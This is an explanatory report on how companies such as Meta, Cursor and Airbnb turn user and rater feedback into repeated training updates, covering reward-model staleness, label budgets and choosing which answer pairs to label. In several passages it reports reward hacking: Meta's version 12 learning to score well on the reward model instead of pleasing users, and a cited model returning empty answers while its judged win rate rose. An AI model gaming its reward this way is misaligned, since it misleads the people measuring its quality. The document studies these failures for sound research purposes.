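| Version | Release date | Lift in breadth | Lift in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
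| 9 | 11 September 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| 10 | 30 September 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| 11 | 25 October 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| 12 | 25 November 2024 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| 13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| 14 | 14 February 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±4.0) |
| 15 | 25 March 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions had a positive lift. Seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both. If we count only gains larger than the margin of error, five versions improved breadth, five improved depth and four improved both. This is still a good record for a product that was changing every month. The one clear failure was version 12, which had learned to score well on the reward model more than to please users.

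New features account for some of the gains. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and Meta attributes that version's entire gain, a 1.7% lift in breadth, to the feature. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, and Meta calls this the main cause of that version's lift. The larger gains from version 11 onward are better evidence that the training loop works.

If all eight lifts had lasted and compounded, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74%. But a seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting improvement from the appeal of something new. Depth also leaves out anyone who wasn't active, so a release would raise it by driving away people who send two messages a week. A gain in depth is therefore more trustworthy when breadth rises too, as it did with versions 11, 13 and 14.

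Most of the improvement in how well the characters followed their instructions came before launch. An AI judge found that version 2 broke its character's instructions in 26.6% of answers, compared with 7.5% for version 7 and 5.8% for version 8. Raters had been marking these violations and rewriting the answers, so most of the gain came from paid and internal feedback, without large-scale public traffic.

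### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a much faster loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor's Composer model writes software by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor had trained it mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer's behaviour. Live training uses the reactions of real programmers instead.

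The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts those responses into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights, runs automatic tests on the result and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day to people who use "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

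Cursor reported that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These results are encouraging, but Cursor didn't publish margins of error, starting rates or the length of the tests. It also didn't say whether the gains came from one update or dozens, so the gain from a single five-hour cycle is unknown.

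Live training also makes it harder to judge how good each attempt was, a problem that Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks discussed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and 12 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.75, so each success counts as 0.25 above average and each failure as 0.75 below it. A real user's request produces only one attempt, so if it succeeds, the developer can't easily tell whether the model did something clever or the task was easy. Averaging out this uncertainty takes many more requests, which helps explain why Jackson and colleagues need such large batches.

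Meta avoids the problem because its reward model can score any number of answers to a stored conversation. This is one of the main benefits of paying raters.

Cassano also said live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Composer 2 therefore first learned to reason and use tools in simulation. Live training, which Dzhulgakov called the cherry on top, was a final improvement.

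### What became of Cursor's method

A few weeks after Cursor released Composer 2, at the time of the Sequoia interview, live training was still producing a new version every few hours. Cassano said the team was trying to shorten that interval. He wouldn't say what the reward signal was when the interviewer asked.

By mid-2026, Cursor was describing a slower way to use feedback. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour there, explained in a talk that users' ratings and comments, engineers' own experience and A/B tests all guide the design of new tests and harder training tasks. The model then learns from those tasks in a separate training loop (Robinson, 2026, *Recursive Model Improvement*). Users' reactions help determine what to train for, but needn't serve as the reward. A company could run both loops, using the slow one to build a new model and the fast one to adjust it after release.

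Cursor had said that a shortage of computing power was limiting its training. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, teamed up with Cursor on training in April 2026 and completed a $60 billion purchase of the company in August. By then the two companies had released the jointly built Grok 4.5 and 4.6, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. On 30 November 2026, Cursor became Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) covers the product's new name and interface but not how its models learn from users, so it's unclear whether the five-hour loop continued under SpaceX.

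### Airbnb's support staff as raters

Airbnb tried a third arrangement, in which the people who used the model at work also labelled its answers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 40 support workers who answered messages from customers in the US. For each case, the system searched Airbnb's documents and suggested two replies. The worker chose the better one, said whether they would use it and why, marked which documents were relevant and noted any missing information.

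Because these workers had to send a reply to a real customer, they had a reason to judge carefully that ordinary raters lack. Reviewers checked whether the workers' labels matched what they then wrote. They found 83% agreement for choices between replies, up from 64% under Airbnb's previous process of labelling stored cases. For document relevance, agreement rose from 44% to 92%.

The new process cut the time per update from three months to weeks. The helpfulness score for replies rose from 0.658 to 0.713, but a model trained on labels from the old process reached 0.691, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on the new loop. The test cases also came from the new process, which probably favoured the model trained on it. Workers used the final model's suggestions 4.5% more often than the original's. The loop's main benefit was probably speed, with a smaller improvement in label quality.

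The median times for the four labelling tasks add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for a worker who labelled 11 cases. Using mean times instead gives almost three hours, because some labels took very long. Zhao and colleagues report that the workers were about as productive as coworkers who didn't label anything, which is surprising if they spent an extra hour a day on it. The pilot was short, and the team warns that people may tire of the task.

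Much of the labelling can wait until the customer has an answer. In a test on about 2,000 cases, delay made almost no difference to the quality of the comparisons, but agreement on the notes about missing information fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, presumably because workers forgot what they had needed to look up. Airbnb also found that adding historical data to the new labels improved the precision of the document search by 4% on recent cases and 8% on older ones.

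A feedback loop can improve an assistant without retraining the model that writes its answers. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) used feedback to fix parts of an NVIDIA assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. They replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that routed each question with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which was 96% accurate and cut the delay by 70%. Such a small model is much cheaper to retrain, which makes frequent updates practical for companies without Meta's budget.

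### Engagement and kept edits are proxies

These companies measured what people did with their models but didn't measure whether people were better off. Someone may send a chatbot more messages because they enjoy its company, because they find it hard to stop, or because it misunderstood their earlier messages. All of these count as engagement in Meta's measures. For a product meant for entertainment, more use is probably some evidence of enjoyment, but it's poor evidence of well-being.

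Kept edits are a better proxy, since a programmer who dislikes an edit can easily undo it. But people also keep code they haven't read, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Fewer complaints could mean that users are happier or that the unhappiest have left. At Airbnb, a worker in a hurry might send an acceptable suggestion that doesn't solve the customer's problem. Zhao and colleagues propose tracking customer satisfaction and the time taken to resolve each case, which would come closer to measuring the benefit.

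A company doesn't have to wait for such evidence before every release. It could follow a sample of kept edits for several months and count how many later needed fixing, or ask a sample of chatbot users whether they were glad they had spent the time. If the slow measure stops improving while the fast one keeps rising, the company should change the reward.

### How short a cycle should be

| | Meta | Cursor, March 2026 | Airbnb pilot |
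|---|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 19 to 41 days | As little as five hours | Weeks |
| Delay before feedback | Minutes for a user's reply, longer for raters' labels | Usually under an hour | During or soon after the case |
| Role of raters | Supply the main reward | None described in the live loop | Support staff label while working |
| Checks on a new version | Automatic tests, safety review and a seven-day A/B test | Automatic tests, with some A/B tests | Tests on selected cases, partly scored by AI judges |
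| Not disclosed | Number of raters and labels, absolute levels of engagement | Reward formula, size and length of A/B tests | Number of updates, long-term results |

The best evidence for short cycles is an experiment in *CharacterFlywheel*. Meta trained two copies of one model by reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. That difference in depth is larger than the total gain from five of the eight releases.

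Recent conversations help because a chatbot's prompt includes everything it has already said. If an old version filled its answers with emojis and the new one doesn't, old conversations train the new version to continue from answers it wouldn't have written. Recent conversations may also reflect new users and topics, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Meta also doesn't say how old the older conversations were. The result supports monthly updates over reusing conversations from several versions ago, but it doesn't show whether updating every five hours is better still.

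Cursor also has reason to hurry because its rewards reflect the behaviour of the version users saw, and repeated training on old rewards can push a change too far. Suppose a model asks too few questions before editing, and users' reactions favour asking more. After one update it may ask the right number, but training on the old reactions again would still push it to ask more. Jackson and colleagues therefore try to train on reactions to the current version or one very close to it.

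The faster the cycle, however, the harder it is to test each release on users. Cursor could produce 33 versions in the time that Meta takes to run one A/B test. More traffic doesn't fully solve this, because finding out whether people come back next week takes a week. Small improvements are also hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of observations needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

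where p is the starting rate and d is the change to be detected. Suppose half of all edits survive. An increase of 2.28% would bring the rate to 51.14%, so d is 0.0114 and each group needs about 31,000 edits. A popular coding tool can collect that many quickly. But if the increase came from 20 equal updates, confirming just one of them would take 400 times as many edits, or about 12 million per group. The real numbers would be higher, because one user makes many edits and they aren't independent.

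A company that updates every few hours therefore has to rely on automatic tests to check each release and A/B tests to check progress over many releases. That seems acceptable if it can quickly detect faults and reverse a release. Meta's slower schedule is better for a product where a bad answer could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

Longer tasks will probably also force Cursor to update Composer less often. When Composer suggests a short edit, the user usually responds within an hour. If it works alone for eight hours and the user reviews the result the next morning, Cursor may have released three newer versions by then. Cursor would have to train on feedback about an outdated model or wait longer between updates, and Cassano expects to wait longer.

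Long tasks also produce fewer reactions. A programmer who makes 30 short requests a day can react 30 times, but one who assigns three long tasks can react only three times. With the same number of users, it would take ten times as long to collect the same number of reactions. Jackson and colleagues expect each reaction to be clearer, because the user will be judging finished work. But it will also be harder to tell which of the model's actions made that work good or bad.

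For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor tried to solve this by giving feedback on individual steps. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recalculates the probability of each next action. It then trains the model towards those probabilities for that step alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues used users' complaints in much the same way. But someone has to know where the hint belongs, and a user who comes back after eight hours to find a broken feature usually can't say which of several hundred steps broke it.

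## How many fresh human labels each cycle needs

A reward model becomes stale, meaning less accurate, as the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared, even though the labels still correctly record the raters' choices. The usual fix is to collect a batch of fresh labels on the current policy's answers.

More labels on the old policy's answers may not help at all. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a reward model can become inaccurate as the policy changes, even if its developer has an unlimited supply of these labels. A reward model simplifies people's preferences, and training makes it most accurate on the answers that are most common in its data. Suppose raters prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or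 subtract a fixed amount per word. If the old policy writes 100 to 200 words, the best fit is a bonus for length, however many labels the developer collects. Once the policy has learned to write 500 words, the best fit is a penalty. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they can make the same mistake about subtler qualities.

### Reweighting the old labels

One response is to keep the old labels but count some of them more heavily. Ackermann and colleagues weight each comparison by how much likelier the current policy is than the original one to write that pair of answers:

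weight = (P_now(A) × P_now(B)) ÷ (P_old(A) × P_old(B))

If the current policy is three times as likely to write answer A as the policy that generated it, and half as likely to write answer B, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. Retraining with these weights makes the reward model more accurate on answers like those the current policy writes. The team retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, and each time also made the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty.

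In a summarisation test with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 63% with ordinary RLHF to 74% with the correction. A larger reward model replaced the raters throughout. The gains for chatbots were smaller. For example, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 66.1% to 69.5%.

Most of the gain probably came from moving the reference model. In a comparison of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights could make little difference because the team raised the probability ratios to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They did this because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of word probabilities, so the raw ratios can be enormous.

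Reweighting also can't supply information that the old labels lack, such as what people think of 500-word answers if nobody ever compared any. The method needs the original policy's probability for every stored answer, which a company may not have if some of the answers came from other models. Ackermann and colleagues compared it only with other methods that use no new human labels, so nobody knows how many fresh labels it could save. It's worth trying between refreshes because it adds only computing time, but it isn't a good reason to cut a labelling budget.

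### Meta's reward models after a month

*CharacterFlywheel* provides the best published evidence on how quickly a production reward model becomes outdated. Meta trained four versions of its single-answer reward model between September and December 2024, each on all the labels collected by then, and tested every version on every batch of labels. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of raters' choices that the reward model predicted correctly, first for stored conversations and then for live chats between raters and characters.

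| Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The November reward model scored 61.9% on December's stored conversations and 54.6% on its live chats (guessing would score 50%). Retraining with the December labels raised these scores to 74.2% and 66.9%, a gain of 12.3 points each. The earlier reward models did even worse on the batch that followed them, and on live chats they were barely better than guessing.

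The pattern doesn't fit policy drift as the main cause. Meta released one new version of the policy between consecutive batches, so the September reward model was one release behind in October and three behind in December. If drift were the main cause, the reward model's accuracy should have fallen with each release. On stored conversations, it dropped to 57% at once and then stayed about there, although it could have fallen further.

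Other things changed from batch to batch. Users brought new topics, and Meta revised some of its questions to raters as it added features and found new faults. Some of the answers raters compared came from a pool of models or from special rewriting prompts, so they didn't necessarily reflect the current policy. Meta may also have hired new raters, though it doesn't say.

The guidelines may have changed too. Meta says it kept them consistent, with minimal adjustments, but also that it adjusted them for versions 13 to 15 because version 12 used too many emojis. The December batch falls between versions 12 and 13, so it may include labels given under the new guidelines. If so, the change did little harm, because December was the batch that the previous reward model predicted best. The December reward model also did at least as well on the three older batches as the models trained when those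 batches were new, apart from a small drop on October's live chats. If raters had begun to reward what they used to penalise, training on the new labels should have made the model worse at predicting the old ones.

The most likely explanation is that each batch contained new kinds of comparison, some because the policy had changed and some because the prompts had. The 12.3 points therefore reflect the combined effect of all the month's changes, and the policy's share is unknown.

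A company could tell the causes apart with a few hundred labels. Its current raters would compare answers from the old policy, and separately answers from the new one, on the same new prompts. If the reward model does well on the old policy's answers but badly on the new one's, the policy has drifted. If it does badly on both, the prompts or the raters have changed, and the raters could relabel some old comparisons to show which. The remedy depends on the cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeated data collection when the policy drifts, but calibration tasks and periodic audits when the raters drift. Buying more labels from raters who have drifted would only teach the reward model their new habits.

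### Fresh labels add to the old ones

Meta needed new labels for its December reward model, but it didn't need to redo the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of combining old and new labels over four simulated rounds. In each round, a large reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in place of human raters. The policy did best when the team trained its reward model on the labels from every round, and less well when they used only the latest labels or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. By the last round, the best method had four times as much data as the others, which probably explains why it did better. A company that has already paid for its old labels therefore has good reason to keep them.

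The gains shrank after the third round, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found that once a policy had learned to exploit one reward model, it often failed to recover when training continued with a better one. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was safer. A company that refreshes its labels too late may therefore have to discard some of its training.

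Meta also kept its old labels for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it collected new comparisons in each of six rounds and trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because the policy learns directly from the answers in DPO, so their age matters more.

Fresh labels can also entrench an error. If a policy has learned to pad all its answers, raters compare one padded answer with another, and no label records that they would have preferred a short one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse this kind of loop mathematically in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. A policy trained only to maximise its current reward learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and its answers then become the next round's training data. In their small-scale experiments, this was most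 likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They propose a penalty during training that accounts for how the policy's answers will alter the next reward model, and it worked on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

A simpler precaution is to include answers from another variant of the model. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an earlier open model, each comparison paired answers from two variants. If only one has learned to pad its answers, raters can prefer the other's.

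### One rater for training, several for testing

Raters often disagree, so a company has to decide whether to buy one label for each of 3,000 comparisons or three labels for each of 1,000. Meta tested this with comparisons from user traffic, each judged by three people. It trained the single-answer reward model on three versions of the same data and evaluated it in two ways.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
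|---|---|---|
| None of them | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only those on which all three raters agreed | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including contradictory ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One label per comparison, chosen at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Single labels worked as well as unanimous ones for training, since disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Unanimous labels are also expensive. If three raters each independently pick the better answer 75% of the time, all three will agree on only 44% of comparisons, so a company would have to buy nearly 6,900 labels to get 1,000 unanimous comparisons.

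In testing, however, the choice of labels mattered: training seemed to have achieved almost nothing when judged against single labels, but unanimous labels showed a gain of about four points. The contrast was less stark for Meta's other reward model, which compares two answers directly. It gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5 to 6 on unanimous ones.

Noisy labels make a reward model's improvement look smaller than it is, because the model is marked wrong when it is right and the rater is wrong. With the same imaginary raters, a reward model that improves from 70% to 80% true accuracy appears to improve only from 60% to 65%. When all three raters agree, they are right 96% of the time, and measured against only those labels, the same model appears to improve from 69% to 78%.

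A company should generally use one rater per training comparison and several per test comparison. Meta used three raters per comparison in Llama 2's main human evaluation, after finding that five made no significant difference. Labelling many more comparisons once each would also reveal an improvement eventually, but repeated labels show how often raters agree. Without that information, the company can't tell whether 70% accuracy is poor or close to the limit set by rater disagreement. It should keep some disputed comparisons in a separate test, since the unanimous ones tend to be easy.

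Meta's experiment was about how engaging an answer was, which is a matter of taste. *CharacterFlywheel* warns that factual work may need stricter agreement in training as well. If a single rater approves a wrong dosage, for example, that is an error rather than a difference in taste.

### Four recurring needs

A company uses training labels to teach its reward model which of the current policy's answers people prefer, and it needs new ones whenever the reward model becomes outdated. It would still need some human labels if it stopped training the reward model.

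Evaluation labels measure whether a new reward model or policy is better than the last. They must stay out of training, because a model can score well on labels it was trained on by memorizing them. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch of Llama 2 labels for this purpose. A company can add old test labels to the training set once it stops using them for evaluation.

If a company uses an AI judge, a general language model prompted to compare or score answers, people have to audit it by labelling some of the same answers. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, used 300 random samples for this. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and agreement between a person and an AI judge reached 90% in the best case. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) used 600 pairwise judgments to check AI judges of long research reports, with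 two people labelling every comparison.

A sample of 300 conversations measures the judge's agreement with human labellers to within about five percentage points, which is enough to detect a bad judge. But if 2% of a product's users write in Polish, the sample will contain only about six Polish conversations, and the judge could be useless in Polish without anyone noticing. An audit also applies only to the kinds of answer in the sample, so the company has to repeat it as the policy changes.

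Finally, new failures need targeted labels. Meta's characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, partly because the reward model scored English answers higher. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and added examples of the failure to its other training data. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. A separate measure improved less, with version 15 matching the language of Hindi chats 86% of the time, up from 62% for version 13. Meta doesn't say how many comparisons this took. Sampling conversations at random would waste labels, since most conversations aren't in Hindi.

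### Signs that a refresh is due

The most direct check is to buy a few labels on the current policy's answers and see how well the reward model predicts them. On stored conversations, every one of Meta's reward models scored at least ten points lower on the next batch than on its own batch. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, detecting a ten-point drop takes about 280 fresh comparisons and as many from the previous batch. Even if the reward model passes, the fresh comparisons can be added to the next training set.

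Meta can spot some problems without fresh human labels by calculating how often its reward models score a new version's answers above the previous version's. For version 12, the failed release, this win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. Meta now treats a large gap between the two as a warning sign and tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

The 65% limit looks unreliable. *CharacterFlywheel* states that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but its own results give version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on users' conversations, and that version produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two rates distinguishes version 12 from version 14 better, at 27 points and 11 points respectively. But because there is only one clear failure to learn from, a company should treat a high value on either measure only as a reason to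 buy a few hundred labels.

Ratings can show that a company needs different prompts more than extra labels. As Llama 2 improved, raters increasingly said that one answer was only negligibly better than the other or that they were unsure. The helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices when raters saw a significant difference and 55% when they saw almost none. Another 10,000 labels on such close pairs would have improved the reward model little. Meta asked its raters to write progressively harder prompts, which makes the two answers more likely to differ.

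A company will probably also need new labels after it changes the product or the guidelines. For example, a reward model trained before a chatbot could send pictures was trained on no examples showing when the chatbot should send one.

### How many labels companies buy

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, and 45% of them came in the last three weeks. Few companies have published comparably exact figures since Meta released these in 2023.

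| Project | Fresh human labels | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weekly rounds, 2022 | 22,000 comparisons, on top of 96,000 earlier ones | About five weeks |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 5,561 comparisons in the first week, 249,356 in the last | 14 weeks |
| Airbnb's pilot, 2025 | Labels on more than 5,000 cases, up to four kinds per case | About 440 cases a day |
| *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026 | Not disclosed | 15 versions |
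| Cursor's live loop, 2026 | No paid labels described | Cycles of about five hours |

These are the amounts companies bought, which may be far from what they needed. Llama 2's batches grew because Meta added raters and the raters got faster. The reward models were still improving when collection stopped, so the total doesn't mark the point where more labels stopped helping.

At Airbnb, many labels may have been unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues used an AI judge to filter out inconsistent or poor examples, which removed 34.5% of the data for the model that writes replies. Citations improved, while helpfulness and correctness stayed about the same. A company that filters this strictly has to buy about three labels for every two it uses.

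Comparing whole models can also take a lot of labels. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where unpaid visitors compare answers from two models. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes, or roughly 8,000 per model, which is enough to measure a win rate to within about one percentage point. A company that pays for 1,000 comparisons can measure a win rate only to within about three points, so it will miss small improvements.

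None of these companies has published a test of how few fresh labels its loop needs. As a rough guess, a product that refreshes its labels monthly might need 1,000 test comparisons judged by three people each, 300 AI judgments audited by two people each, and 1,000 labels for new failures, which comes to 4,600 labels. Training labels at Anthropic's 2022 pace would add about 19,000, making nearly 24,000 a month. This assumes the company already has a large stock of older labels, as Anthropic did.

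The number of releases needn't affect this total much. A company that updates its model every five hours could use one month's labels for all 144 versions it ships in 30 days. If the policy or the traffic changes faster than expected, the check on 280 fresh comparisons should reveal it, and the company can buy the next batch early.

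## Getting more from each label by choosing what to ask

The number of labels a company needs also depends on which answers it asks raters to compare. Suppose a prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative, and the policy's answers include "Positive.", "Positive sentiment." and "Neutral." A rater who compares the first and third teaches the reward model which answer is right, whereas comparing the first two only records a preference in wording.

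Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this prompt in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* to illustrate a version of online training that also looks for the most informative pair of answers.

### Picking the pair

For each prompt in a batch of 64, the policy generates 16 answers. These form 120 possible pairs, of which the labeller judges only one.

To choose that pair, the method estimates how uncertain the reward model is by adding an ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads. Each head produces its own reward from the same internal representation of the prompt and answer. Part of each head is a random network that never changes, and the rest learns from the labels. The heads come to give similar rewards where there are plenty of labels, but their random parts keep the rewards different where there are few. The ensemble increases the size of the reward model by less than 5%.

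For every pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry formula converts each head's two rewards into a probability that answer A will win. The method picks the pair for which this probability has the largest variance across the 100 heads.

Picking the pair with the highest variance is different from picking the pair with an average prediction closest to 50%. Suppose all 100 heads give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred. The variance is zero, so the method will avoid the pair. If half the heads give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. A label on this pair is worth buying because it will be evidence against half of the heads, whichever answer the labeller prefers.

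After labellers make the 64 choices, the method immediately updates the reward model and then the policy. The policy trains on the pair the labeller judged and on the answers with the highest and lowest rewards among the 16. It then trains on another 64 prompts using only the reward model's scores, so it generates about 32 answers for every label.

### A small nudge against collapse

Online training has a tendency to improve a policy for a while and then ruin it. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that tells training how far to raise or lower an answer's probability:

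signal for answer A = P(A preferred to B) − 0.5 + ε

If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning, the signals without ε are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. Training still favours A but pushes B down less. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results.

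Research on related algorithms suggests why the nudge works. Training can't raise an answer's probability above 1, but it can lower the logarithm of a bad answer's probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how this eventually produces degenerate behaviour when a policy trains on answers it didn't just write. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), a shift of the same form as the nudge makes the policy imitate its own recent answers, which keeps it close to text that makes sense. The drawback is that the policy learns less from its bad answers.

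*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every signal makes no difference on average when the answers are a random sample from the current policy. The constant matters in Asghari and colleagues' case, possibly because they train on selected answers, such as the best and worst of 16.

### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

The method matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. The policy was a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The win rate is the average probability that its answer would beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

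All of these choices came from the Gemini-based simulator trained on human feedback, not from people. The simulator is much larger than the policy, so its preferences are probably too complex for the policy to copy easily. But its choices always follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes. Real raters get tired, misread answers and disagree with one another for reasons the formula leaves out.

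The simulator also did the grading, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have appeared to improve. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with a different reward model. In that paper, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to return an empty answer to all 16 prompts in a sample, while its win rate rose above 70%. The answers that Asghari and colleagues print are sensible, so nothing this crude seems to have happened in their experiment. But people would have to grade the answers to rule out subtler problems.

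The tenfold figure also combines the effects of online training, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Online training beat offline training even with randomly chosen pairs. A company that retrains every week on fresh answers already gets some of that benefit, so choosing better pairs would probably reduce the number of labels it needs by less than a factor of ten.

### The projected 1,000-fold gain

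Asghari and colleagues project that with a million labels their method would match offline training on a billion, a gain of 1,000-fold. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number of labels at which the policy ties with the original model, and b sets how fast the policy's losses shrink as n grows. If b is 0.3, ten times as many labels would halve the losses.

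Let a₁ and b₁ describe the new method and a₂ and b₂ describe offline training. If offline training needs m labels to match the new method's n, the two win rates are equal when

(n/a₁)^(−b₁) = (m/a₂)^(−b₂)

Solving for m and dividing by n gives

gain = m/n = constant × n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

The gain therefore grows as a power of n. Going from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies n by 50 and raises the projected gain from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100, so the exponent is ln 100 ÷ ln 50, or about 1.18. The table shows what this exponent implies and what would happen if it were half as large.

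| Labels for the new method | Gain with exponent 1.18 | Offline labels needed to match | Gain with exponent 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 66 | 6.6 million | 26 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 100 |

The projection is much weaker evidence than the measured gain. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so the projection assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as offline training used. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, but a nine-billion-parameter model may well stop improving before that. The gain will shrink if the new method levels off first. If offline training does, no number of labels will let it catch up, and the gain has no meaningful value.

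Small errors in measuring win rates matter too, because learning curves flatten as labels are added. If ten times as many labels raise the offline win rate by only two points, misjudging the new method's win rate by two points changes its estimated gain in label efficiency tenfold. The 1,000-fold figure is too uncertain to justify cutting a labelling budget. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, likewise describes the measured gain as solid within the simulator but expresses caution about that figure.

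### Other methods save less

Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier methods at two- to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts. The earlier findings also differ on which pairs to choose. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested the same variance rule while keeping the language model fixed. The rule did worse than double Thompson sampling, which picks two heads at random and compares the answers each one scores highest. The variance rule can waste labels on measuring exactly how bad a poor answer is, whereas double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best.

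Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found a bigger problem with choosing the most uncertain pair. They collected answers from 30 open models and used an AI judge to label the chosen pairs. They then trained a reward model and used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
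|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer against a small one's, unlabelled | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than choosing at random, and did not clearly improve the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large gap worked well for both. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. The unlabelled Qwen pairs produced the best policy but a poor reward model, so they are unsuitable for a training loop that depends on a reward model.

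*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, asking about near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. The two recommendations may suit different training methods. A near-tie can help a reward model locate the boundary between better and worse answers, but DPO trains the policy directly on the pair, and a policy learns little from two answers of almost equal quality.

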